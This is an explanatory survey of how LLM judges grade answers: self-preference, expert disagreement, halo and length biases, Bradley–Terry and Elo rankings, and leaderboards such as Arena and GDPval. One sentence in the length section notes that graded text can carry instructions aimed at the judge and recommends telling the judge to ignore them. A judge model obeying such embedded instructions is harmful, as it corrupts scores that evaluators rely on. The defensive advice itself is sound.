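Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found self-preference in every judge they tested. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising US physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The judges also scored the answers on five general criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, but self-preference persisted on 100 of the questions when the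 researchers removed the criteria. The study is limited evidence about rubric scoring because the judges saw all eight answers together and their rankings didn't have to follow their scores.

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found no self-preference, which is compatible with these results. Its judges had an official answer to check against on most questions, and self-preference varies so much between judges that a test of two model families could easily miss it.

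To detect self-preference, an evaluator needs at least one judge from an unrelated model family. Suppose a judge scores all models an average of 3 points higher than the outside judge does, but scores its own answers 7 points higher. The 3 points are leniency, and the other 4 are probably self-preference.

The simplest remedy is a judge unrelated to any of the models under test. If that isn't possible, a mixed panel helps. On LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges from different families cut the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20.15 to 4.18, and for Claude Sonnet's from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval the reductions were too small to be certain. A panel can't remove the bias completely, because its members sometimes wrongly pass an answer on the same criteria. Dropping the criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference on IFEval, but more reasoning didn't.

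### Criteria that divide the experts

Sometimes a judge disagrees with an expert because experts also disagree with one another. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed the variation in HealthBench physicians' verdicts. They attributed 2.4% of it to some physicians being stricter overall and 15.8% to answers meeting some criteria more often than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%.

That 81.8% includes both disagreement between physicians and real differences between answers in whether they meet a criterion. A rough calculation from the study's other figures separates the two. Nearly all cases had two graders, who disagreed 22.5% of the time. With yes-or-no verdicts coded as 1 and 0, the variance within a case is half the disagreement rate, or 0.1125. The variance of all verdicts, 77% of which were "met", is 0.77 × 0.23, or 0.177. Disagreement between physicians therefore makes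 up about 64% of the variation, and agreement beyond chance is only about 0.36.

Very little of the disagreement between physicians comes from some grading more harshly or generously than others, so correcting for strictness would hardly help. When the researchers removed the verdicts of seven unusual graders, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Most of the disagreement arises when particular physicians react differently to particular answers. These disagreements are also hard to predict. Given one disputed case and one undisputed case, a statistical model using features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion picked out the disputed one only 58% of the time.

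Some of these physicians might have graded the same case differently a second time. Nobody in the dataset graded a case twice, so the study can't separate firm differences of opinion from inconsistency. In a study of breast biopsies that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same borderline sample again repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time.

The kind of criterion made little difference to grading among HealthBench's 34 general criteria. It made more difference in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, where the physicians' average macro-F1 was .96 for calculations but .80 for whether an answer had applied medical evidence correctly.

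An evaluator can find disputed criteria by having at least two experts grade the same sample independently. If the experts often disagree on a criterion, a judge's failure to match one of them is weak evidence of a problem with the judge. Adding context that the question lacks, such as the child's age in the fever example, should reduce the disagreement a little.

More graders also help if the disagreements are mostly noise. If one physician's grades have a reliability of .36, the averaging formula gives .63 for three physicians and .74 for five. If the disagreements reflect two defensible opinions, averaging only hides them, and accepting either verdict is better when checking the judge. Nagl cites a study in which judges chosen for how well they matched a single forced label performed up to 31% worse.

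### Qualities nobody listed

In 2009 the education researcher Royce Sadler argued that no list of criteria fixed in advance can fully define quality. A teacher may find an essay brilliant but give it only moderate marks on each criterion, or give high marks to an essay that seems mediocre as a whole. He thought this happens because a rubric contains only a few of the many qualities an experienced marker can recognise. Some of the others matter only when a piece of work has them to an unusual degree or conspicuously lacks them. The marker must then either ignore something important or depart from the published criteria. Criteria also overlap, so adding up the points can count one strength twice.

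An answer could score 10/10 on the fever rubric by listing every warning sign, mentioning fluids and explaining how to take a temperature, even if it buried the warning signs in a long paragraph that begins by telling the parent not to worry. A frightened parent might stop reading after the first line and miss the warning signs.

Some of these qualities can become criteria once somebody has noticed them. For example, a new criterion could require the warning signs to come first. Others may be harder to write down. Nagl, who favours rubrics for legal exams, concedes that these may include weighing arguments, judgement and persuasiveness. But if a marker uses an unlisted criterion, the person receiving the grade can't check whether it was applied to everyone.

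An open-ended question revealed unforeseen omissions in Asgari and colleagues' security reports, which supports part of Sadler's argument. But a judge could look up what was missing, so the result may not extend to qualities like persuasiveness.

To look for qualities the rubric misses, an expert can rank about ten answers by overall quality before seeing their rubric scores, then reread the answers whose expert and rubric ranks differ most. The rubric may also be missing something if many answers score near full marks but the expert still sees clear differences between them.

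### Fluent answers with fatal errors

The halo effect, in which an overall impression influences ratings of separate traits, can also distort a rubric grade. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that army officers' ratings of men on physique, intelligence, leadership and character were far more strongly correlated than the traits plausibly could be. Separate criteria are supposed to limit this effect, but a judge reads the whole answer before scoring any of them.

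The Polish exam mentioned earlier, the entrance exam for the National Appeal Chamber, may be an example. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take it under the same time limits as human candidates. The official committee and GPT-4o then both marked the models' written judgments using the committee's criteria. Each cell gives the committee's mark, then GPT-4o's.

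| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik, a Polish model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18, 15 | 10, 18 | 1, 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0, 28 | 0, 28 | 0, 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5, 27 | 8, 27 | 4, 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 3, 8 |
| **Total (100)** | **37, 88** | **30, 90** | **8, 85** |

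The judgments by Claude and GPT-4.1 read well, and at first even the committee thought they looked legally valid. On closer reading, it found that Claude had cited provisions that don't exist, GPT-4.1 had decided a legal problem that the case didn't contain, and Bielik had dated its judgment before the appeal. GPT-4o gave all three nearly the same high marks on every criterion. A halo effect would produce such marks, but GPT-4o may instead have been unable to check the law, even though it was given the correct analysis. Rewriting one of the judgments in clumsy language would help distinguish these explanations, because only a halo effect would lower the judgment's marks for substance.

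To pass, a candidate needed at least 50 points and no fundamental error. The committee's totals were all below 50, so in this case the points reflected the errors when a grader noticed them, but GPT-4o did not notice them.

Even if a better judge had caught these errors, the answers could still have passed on their total scores. If GPT-4o had correctly given 0 for the legal provisions and left its other marks unchanged, the totals would have been 60, 62 and 57, all passes. A judge therefore has to find the error, and the scoring rule has to give it enough weight.

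GPT-4o is an old model and three judgments on one case are a small sample, but newer judges also give credit for reasoning that isn't there. In *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), four models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, graded 224 handwritten maths answers from high-school exams against step-by-step rubrics. The models were wrong by two points or more on 26% to 49% of the answers. A second human grader, who regraded 50 of them, was never that far off. The researchers examined 64 of Gemini's large errors. The most common kind (26 cases) involved calculation mistakes, where Gemini often gave partial credit for logic the student hadn't written down. In another 20, it was too lenient about gaps in the argument.

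All four judges did better on model-written solutions than on human-written solutions to the same problems. Gemini's rate of large errors, for example, fell from 28.7% to 12.8%. A judge that passes a check on model-written answers may therefore still be unsafe for grading people's answers.

An evaluator can test for this failure by giving the judge a few fluent answers that experts have failed. If those answers score about as well as good ones, the judge isn't ready. Nagl also proposes that the judge quote the passage that earns each point and that a program check whether the quote appears in the answer. This would stop the judge from giving credit for text that isn't there, but the program can't determine whether the passage is correct or whether the student stated a rule only to reject it.

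*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* gives an answer zero for a case if it contains any safety-critical error, instead of deducting points. Physicians wrote the benchmark's 715 criteria for critical errors in advance, for 365 cases based on laboratory reports. The automated grader's macro-F1 on these criteria was .91, close to the physicians' average of .93. A judge can therefore find serious errors about as well as physicians do if the rubric names them, at least in the answers of the one model checked. Because a false alarm would also reduce a score to zero, a person should confirm any such error.

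### Whether rubrics reward length

Because longer answers tend to meet more criteria, rubrics should favour them to some extent even when the judge is completely indifferent to length.

Researchers tested the effect of answer length on the same medical benchmark by asking two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to 406 cases. The median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Both models' scores rose with length, even though each extra sentence could introduce an error that would cancel the whole score.

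The experiment shows that an instruction to write more can raise a model's score even though the model itself is unchanged. A comparison between a model that writes briefly by default and one that writes at length will therefore partly measure that difference in default length. The experiment doesn't show that the judge favored length itself, because more detailed answers usually contain more relevant content as well.

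A judge biased toward length itself would give higher marks to longer answers even when they met no more of the criteria. The evidence for this bias is mixed. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which some LLM judges gave high scores to long medical answers even after the researchers had paired them with unrelated questions. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) provides evidence against such a bias. The models it tested on student essays differed from human raters mainly in strictness. One of them, Llama 3.1 70B, seemed less inclined than people to treat length as quality on some essays. On another set, its scores followed length somewhat more closely than the human scores did, but their correlation with length was only .33.

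Length can also make other biases worse. On HealthBench and LiveCodeBench, judges favored their own answers more when those answers were longer, perhaps because mistakes are harder to find in long answers.

A padding test shows whether longer answers score higher because of their length or because they meet more criteria. The evaluator adds irrelevant sentences to some of the answers and grades them again. If the scores rise, the judge is rewarding length itself, and the evaluator should change the prompt or the judge. If they don't, any advantage longer answers have comes from meeting more criteria, and whether that is fair depends on what the reader needs. For example, a parent with a feverish child may be better off with the three most important points than with all ten.

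Where brevity matters, the question can include a length limit that applies to every model. Dividing the score by the length works less well, because a 100-character answer that earns 2 points out of 10 would beat a 600-character answer that earns all 10. A limit also makes it harder for a model trained on rubric scores to win by mentioning everything that might be in the rubric. The text being graded can contain instructions aimed at the judge, so the prompt should clearly mark where that text begins and ends and tell the judge not to follow any instructions inside it.

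## Comparing answers in pairs and turning the choices into a ranking

A judge doesn't need a list of criteria to compare two answers, so nobody has to write, order or weight the criteria. But someone has to decide which answers to pair, and then combine hundreds or thousands of choices into a ranking.

### Setting up the comparisons

Both answers in a pair should respond to the same question, and the judge shouldn't know who wrote them. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed model names from the file names but warn that experts may still have recognised some models by their style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok.

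Each answer should come first about half the time. With human judges, a random order is usually enough. An LLM judge can see every pair in both orders, which doubles the cost. Contradictory verdicts then average out to a tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, averaged the probabilities that the judge model gave to each verdict across the two orders. If answer A gets a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, the verdicts conflict, but the average of 0.65 favours A. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy on one set of labelled pairs from 89.7% to 90.5%, a small gain on a model that is now old.

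Some evaluations also let the judge call a tie. The usual ranking formula doesn't account for ties, so *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts each one as half a win for both sides. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions whether a tie means that two models are equally strong. It found that ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of the outcomes by 1% to 3%. This makes sense if many ties come from easy questions, which both models answer well even when one is stronger.

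Whoever runs a comparison can define "better" or leave it to the judges. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to decide which answer best fits their needs. The AI testing company Artificial Analysis sets more specific criteria in its AA-Briefcase benchmark, where judges decide which of two pieces of work is more thorough, rigorous and well supported, and separately which is more professionally presented.

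### The Bradley–Terry model

Counting wins is fair only if all the answers faced similar opponents. Winning 12 of 20 comparisons against strong answers may be more impressive than winning 14 of 20 against weak ones. The Bradley–Terry model accounts for differences in opponents by estimating the strengths of all the answers together.

Suppose every answer has a positive "worth", and its chance of winning is its share of the pair's total worth. If X is worth *a* and Y is worth *b*, X wins with probability *a* / (*a* + *b*). An answer worth three times as much as its opponent therefore wins three times in four. Writing the worths as powers of *e*, with *a* = e^x and *b* = e^y, gives each answer a strength (*x* or *y*) that can be any number, positive or negative:

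P(X beats Y) = e^x / (e^x + e^y)

The probability that Y wins is e^y / (e^x + e^y). Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds that X wins, which are e^x / e^y, or e^(x − y). Taking the natural logarithm leaves:

log odds that X beats Y = x − y

So the chance of winning depends only on the difference in strength. If X beats Y in 15 of 20 comparisons, the odds are 15 to 5, or 3, and the difference is ln 3 = 1.10. If Y beats Z in 12 of 20, the odds are 1.5 and the difference is 0.41. Adding differences is the same as multiplying odds, so the odds that X beats Z are 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. X should therefore win 4.5 / 5.5 of the time, or about 16 times in 20, although nobody has compared the two. (Thurstone's older model, which uses the normal curve, gives almost the same prediction.)

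Real choices are rarely this consistent. Suppose the judge then compares X with Z, and X wins only 11 of 20. No set of strengths matches all three results, so a program computes the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. With those strengths, each answer's predicted total of wins equals its actual total. X has won 26 of its 40 comparisons, and Y and Z have won 17 each, so Y and Z have equal strengths and X's is 0.62 higher.

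| Pair | Observed wins for the first answer | Predicted wins |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Y against Z | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| X against Z | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Every prediction is off by two, which is well within chance for so few comparisons.

A ranking also needs margins of error. For a single pair, an approximate 95% interval for the difference in strength is:

ln(wins / losses) ± 1.96 × √(1/wins + 1/losses)

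For 15 wins and 5 losses, this interval runs from 0.09 to 2.11, so X is probably better than Y but may be only slightly better. The original prediction for X against Z combines the errors of two such estimates, so X's long-run rate against Z could be from 11 to 19 wins in 20. That wide range is a good reason to compare X and Z directly.

When there are many answers, one way to calculate the intervals is the bootstrap. A program draws a new set of votes at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, then fits the strengths again and records how much they change. *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers about scientific literature, does this 100 times. The intervals show only how much luck could have affected the result and don't account for any bias the voters share.

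### Elo points and the order of updates

Most leaderboards convert strengths into Elo points, a scale from chess on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1:

Elo difference = 400 × log₁₀(odds) ≈ 173.7 × (x − y)

X's original lead of 1.10 over Y is therefore about 191 points. A lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of the time, and a lead of 100 means winning 64%.

Elo is also the name of the procedure that chess federations use to update ratings after each game. The winner gains points and the loser gives up the same number, with more points changing hands after a surprise:

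new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. K controls how far one game can move a rating. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) set K to the conventional value of 32 when ranking conference papers.

This procedure gives more weight to recent results. Suppose X and Y start level and K is 32. If X wins 15 comparisons and then loses five, it ends 48 points ahead. If it loses the five first and then wins 15, it ends 243 points ahead. The Bradley–Terry model puts X 191 points ahead in both cases because it is fitted to all the results at once. Favouring recent games makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a finished answer doesn't change. Elo rankings also depend on the choice of K. According to the University of Michigan's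 *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025), Elo rankings depended heavily on how users configured the system, while the Bradley–Terry model has no such settings. Arena and SciArena therefore fit a Bradley–Terry model and use Elo only as a scale.

### Circular preferences

A judge can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. This may be carelessness, but it can also happen when a consistent judge cares about several qualities. Here are three answers ranked on three of them:

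| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Y | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| Z | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

A judge who picks whichever answer is better on two of three qualities can consistently choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. The Bradley–Terry model can't represent this cycle because it places all answers on a single scale. It gives X, Y, and Z the same strength and predicts that either answer in a pair is equally likely to win, even though the judge makes the same choice every time.

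*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions behind the model: preferences are not circular, a single number captures each answer's quality, only the difference between two numbers matters, and judgements of different pairs are independent and don't depend on which judge makes them. These assumptions often fail in practice. Huang and Zhou, for example, cite research that found circular preferences in LLM judges.

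To check for circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, an evaluator can pick some groups of three answers and have the judge compare all three pairs in each. A judge that chooses at random will produce a circle in about a quarter of the groups, so a rate near 25% suggests guessing. If the same circles appear when the judge repeats the comparisons, the judge is probably weighing several qualities, and a separate ranking for each quality would be more informative.

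### The cost of pairs

Comparing every pair of *n* answers takes *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 comparisons, so doubling the number of answers roughly quadruples the work. Ten answers make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950 and 1,000 make 499,500. Scoring each answer separately takes only *n* judgements.

Comparing every pair is unnecessary, because the model can estimate the missing results through shared opponents. Huang and Zhou used only 1,160 comparisons for 232 papers, which form 26,796 possible pairs, so each paper was compared ten times on average. But if no chain of comparisons links one group of answers to another, there is no way to determine which group is stronger.

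If an answer wins all 20 of its comparisons, its odds are 20 to 0 and its estimated strength is infinite. More comparisons with strong opponents usually solve this. Adaptive pairing finds such opponents automatically, but it can inflate the reliability figure, as the exam researchers found.

Ranking models takes more comparisons than ranking answers to one question, because the models have to be compared on many questions. Comparing ten models in every pairing on 220 tasks takes 9,900 comparisons, or 19,800 with both orders. Comparing each model with one fixed reference takes 2,200. The reference should be of middling quality, because if all ten models beat it nearly every time, their results will look almost the same even if some are much better than others.

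### What the ratings leave out

Adding 100 points to every rating changes none of the predictions, so somebody has to choose a reference point for the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Arena fixed an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

A change of scale can look like a change in quality. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 a rating of 1,890. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new version that set human performance at 1,000, and the same model's rating fell by 252 points:

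| | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,890 | 1,638 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,769 | 1,531 |
| Gap | 121 | 107 |
| Implied win rate for Claude | 67% | 65% |

The gap hardly changed, even though the new version also used different judges and let the models work for longer. On the June scale, Claude's 638-point lead over human work implies that the judges would prefer its work about 97% of the time. That figure calls for more caution than the 65%, because if most of a model's comparisons are with other models, its lead over people depends on a chain of estimates.

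The gap between two answers' ratings can also change when new answers join the pool. In the worked example, X led Y by 191 points before the judge compared X with Z, and by 108 points afterwards, although the judge had not compared X with Y again. If the rating model's assumptions were exactly true, new opponents would change such gaps only by chance. In practice, an answer's rating depends partly on which opponents it has faced.

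The best answer in a pool may still be bad. If three answers to the fever question all recommend aspirin, one of them will still rank first. Arena's voters can say that neither answer is good enough, but its older code counted these votes as ties, so they didn't affect the overall level of the ratings. In *Human level representation?*, forum user ehalit suggested counting them as wins for human intelligence over both models. This would give the scale a fixed reference point, although voters would be imagining the human answer rather than reading one.

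### Arena

Three well-known systems use pairwise comparison in different ways:

| | Arena | GDPval | GDPval-AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The visitor who wrote the prompt | Professionals in the relevant occupation | A panel of LLM judges |
| What they compare | Answers from two models | A model's work and a professional's | Work from two models |
| Questions | Whatever visitors ask | 220 professional tasks | The same 220 tasks |
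| Result | Bradley–Terry score on the Elo scale | Share of wins and ties | Elo rating |

Arena began as a research project in 2023 and is now a company. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes. The site then reveals the names. Votes cast after that don't count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Arena also removes votes if an answer reveals the model's identity or if the voter's choices follow a statistically abnormal pattern.

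Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* describes how Arena pairs models. Every battle includes at least one publicly available model, and new or leading models may appear more often than others. Arena reweights the votes so that the uneven sampling doesn't bias the scores. It also corrects for style and for a preference for the answer on the left.

A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard. If its opponents are about equally strong and already have precise ratings, 1,000 votes give a margin of error of about ±22 Elo points. That is precise enough to detect the lead of a model that wins 55% of the time (35 points) but not one that wins 52% (14 points).

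Arena therefore publishes a "rank spread" as well as a rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

The order at the top can depend on very few votes. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a dataset of about 50,000, could change which model came first. They searched for the votes whose removal would matter most, so losing two random votes would rarely have this effect, but the result shows that first and second place were too close to separate.

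*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised Arena for letting companies test models privately and publish selected scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions, each with a margin of ±10 points, the best score will be about 8 points too high on average, just by luck. Companies may still test several versions, but since September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has marked the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. These new votes remove the upward bias if Arena gives them enough weight in the final score.

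### GDPval and GDPval-AA

In GDPval, professionals saw a request with its reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their choices. Each model did every task three times, and three experts compared each result with a human professional's work, for a total of nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. A comparison took more than an hour on average, so evaluating one model took roughly 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

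GDPval compares every model's output with the same professional work, so it can report a simple percentage instead of fitting a ranking. In 2025, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. This percentage is easier to interpret than an Elo rating because it has a fixed reference point outside the pool of models, although it doesn't measure how good the professional work was.

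The experts often disagreed. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two experts' scores. Average agreement was 71%, compared with 50% for coin tosses. An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and less often when it judged the stronger OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link that lower agreement to self-preference and still recommend human experts.

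*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) replaced the experts with a cheap LLM judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and balanced the order of the answers. The judge agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. This looks as good as the agreement between experts, but with so few comparisons the true figure could be from about 55% to 84%.

GDPval-AA also relies on LLM judges, but it compares models with one another. The models being compared can use a command line and browse the web. Since June 2026, a rotating panel of frontier models has judged their work without knowing which model produced it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it samples comparisons and reset the scale to make ratings more stable as new models arrive.

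Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* now fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Opus 5.5's margin of error is ±26 points, and its 10-point lead over Kimi implies that it would win only 51% of their comparisons. Under Arena's rule, its rank spread would run from 1 to 6, so the leaderboard gives little reason to choose it over the next five entries. Those five include two other Claude models and Opus 5.5 itself at a lower effort setting.

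## How length, tone and order sway pairwise choices

If most judges lean towards the longer answer, a million votes will produce a very precise ranking that partly measures length.

### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi and colleagues measured how easily tone and wordiness change a verdict. They took 80 general questions from MT-Bench, an older chat benchmark with answers from six models, and had a judge choose between two answers. A second model then rewrote the losing answer without changing its facts, and the judge chose again. The judges were four open-weight models, a small and a large one from each of the Llama and Qwen families. They saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. For absolute scoring, the same judges scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the higher score counted as the preference.

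One question asks how many passengers boarded a bus at the terminal. The correct answer is 38, but the original response gives 15, and none of the rewrites corrects it. The assertive version calls 15 "indisputable", the wordy one begins "Upon meticulous examination of the conditions delineated", and the flattering one thanks the user for an interesting problem.

| Rewrite of the losing answer | Pairwise verdicts that flipped | Preferences from absolute scores that flipped |
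|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More flattering | 34.9% | 9.7% |

The large judges did no better than the small ones. On average across the three rewrites, each judge flipped 32% to 38% of its pairwise verdicts and 9% to 10% of its score-based preferences.

The second dataset has 400 questions with format rules, like the one about the Arctic. Both answers to each question were supposed to follow all the rules, so a judge of format should have called every pair a tie. The judges were instructed to assess only the format and ignore length. In pairwise comparison, they still called a tie in only 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, though they gave the two answers identical absolute scores in 84.6% to 93.2%.

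### Why absolute scores seldom flip

A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never flip a preference and would tie every time, but its scores would be useless. Part of the gap between the two methods could come from this kind of insensitivity. Suppose a judge's underlying ratings of two answers are 5.9 and 6.1, and an assertive tone adds 0.3 to the weaker one. In a pairwise comparison the winner changes. If the judge reports whole numbers, both answers get a 6 before and after the rewrite, and the same bias leaves no trace. (Tripathi and colleagues averaged the seven possible scores by their probabilities, which would rarely produce exact ties, so the ties they report are presumably between rounded scores.)

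Another of their tests partly answers this objection. They paired an answer that followed all three format rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Both methods usually picked the better answer. When the researchers made the worse answer more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, but the accuracy of absolute scoring hardly changed. Insensitivity can't explain why it held steady, because the absolute scores still separated better answers from worse ones. The evidence for scoring answers separately is good for format rules, which a judge can check one by one.

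The MT-Bench figures are less convincing because Tripathi and colleagues had no neutral rewrite for comparison. If rewording answers without changing their tone would flip 10% of pairwise verdicts, tone would account for only 25 of the 35 percentage points. A stable ranking can also be wrong. When they turned both kinds of judgement into Elo ratings and made the three lowest-ranked models more assertive, those models rose sharply under pairwise comparison and much less under absolute scoring. But the absolute scores had placed GPT-4 among the bottom three of the six models, next to LLaMA-13B, although it was easily the strongest.

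None of these tests used a full rubric. The absolute judge gave a single number, and for the format questions it had one named criterion. A judge that checks a list of facts might be swayed even less by tone, but this study did not test one.

Absolute scores can also follow surface features when the scale is fine enough to separate the answers. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge scored short stories one at a time, from 1 to 5 on five qualities such as empathy and engagement. The 60 pairs of stories each had one from a reasoning model and one from an ordinary model. The reasoning model's story had the higher average score in 59 pairs. Seven human readers, who compared the stories side by side, chose the reasoning model's story only 55.2% of the time and agreed with one another barely more than chance. The judge gave higher engagement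 scores to stories with shorter sentences (a correlation of −.70 with average sentence length), and the reasoning models wrote shorter sentences.

That is only an association, and the readers disagreed so much that no verdict on these stories is clearly right. Still, the judge favored one side almost every time, even when scoring each story separately.

Other biases also appear under both methods. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fairness or Fluency?* that most LLM judges favour an English answer over one in another language. They also cite earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to single answers in less widely used languages. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* reports a length bias in reward models, which score single answers when a language model is being trained. Removing this bias raised the average result of 33 reward models on a standard test by 3.11 points. However,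 reward models usually learn from pairwise preferences, so they may have inherited the bias from those.

### Winners between answers with the same score

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked how stable a judge's choices are when two answers are about equally good. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, judged 29 pairs of deliberately close answers. Each judge compared every pair 50 times and scored each answer 50 times on a 10-point scale.

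The average scores of the two answers to a question differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. Yet both judges usually named a winner, and on average 13.6% of verdicts differed from the most common verdict for that pair. This share varied widely between questions. On half of them it was no more than 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but on 28% it was above 20%. The highest share was 56%, which was possible only because the judge could also call a tie.

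Two runs disagree with each other more often than a single run disagrees with the majority verdict. If 20% of verdicts go against the majority and there are only two outcomes, the chance that two runs differ is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%.

Yagubyan concludes that pairwise choices can exaggerate small differences. The unstable pairs support this, but the stable ones are harder to interpret. Both answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for the scores to differ. When a judge picked the same answer 48 times in 50, its choices may therefore reflect a real difference that the scores didn't capture, or equally a surface feature of the answer.

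Repeating the comparison and taking the majority verdict helps with unstable pairs. In Yagubyan's data, the majority of 11 verdicts had a 95% probability of matching the majority of 50, though the least stable questions required 15 verdicts. Repetition only recovers the judge's usual verdict, which still reflects any preference for flattery.

More recent LLM judges also call fewer ties than people do. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, collected human preferences for 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages and compared them with the choices of 12 LLM judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The annotators judged relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality separately. The annotators called a tie in 13.8% of cases for overall quality, 42.7% for relevance and 72.4% for truthfulness, and the judges did so much less often. On 8.9% of the comparisons,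 the five best judges all gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. In 57% of these cases, the judges picked a winner where the annotator saw a tie.

Human judgments of ties aren't a reliable standard either. When comparing naturalness, annotators called a tie in 2.5% of the Hindi comparisons and 95.1% of the French ones, a gap that probably reflects differences between the annotators more than between the answers. Only one annotator judged each pair, and a colleague then reviewed the work.

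### The answer that comes first

Mikhailov and colleagues showed each pair to the judges in both orders. A judge that picks the first answer both times has contradicted itself.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | First place wins both times | Second place wins both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.1% | 45.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 22.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5 | 83.2% | 1.0% | 6.1% |
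| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.8% | 2.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87.4% | 2.2% | 3.3% |
| Average of all 12 | 64.8% | 15.0% | 4.2% |

In the remaining cases, the verdict changed between a win and a tie. The stronger judges were far more consistent. The judges as a group preferred the first answer, but GPT-5 leaned slightly towards the second. Position had the most influence on verdicts about relevance and the least on those about naturalness. All 12 models are now at least a generation old.

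*The Coin Flip Judge?* also reports a preference for the first answer, but the result is hard to interpret because it is unclear what the label A means. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, answer A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. Yagubyan describes A as the answer shown first, but also describes the order as random from one trial to the next. If A refers to a position, the low rates of disagreement on most questions would mean that the judges picked the same position almost regardless of which answer was in it. If A refers to one model's answers, they could have won more often because they were better.

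People have a position bias too, at least in some settings. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that appear in the middle of ordinary chats. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies.

Swapping the order cancels position bias because the bias changes sides and the quality of the answers doesn't. Let *p* be the advantage of coming first, in log odds:

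- X first: log odds that X wins = (x − y) + *p*
- Y first: log odds that X wins = (x − y) − *p*

Averaging the log odds from the two orders cancels *p* and leaves x − y. Suppose X's true lead is 0.4 and being shown first adds 1.0 to the log odds of winning. X then wins 80% of the time when shown first and 35% when shown second, so a study that always put X first would greatly overrate it. The average of the two log odds is 0.4, a win rate of 60%.

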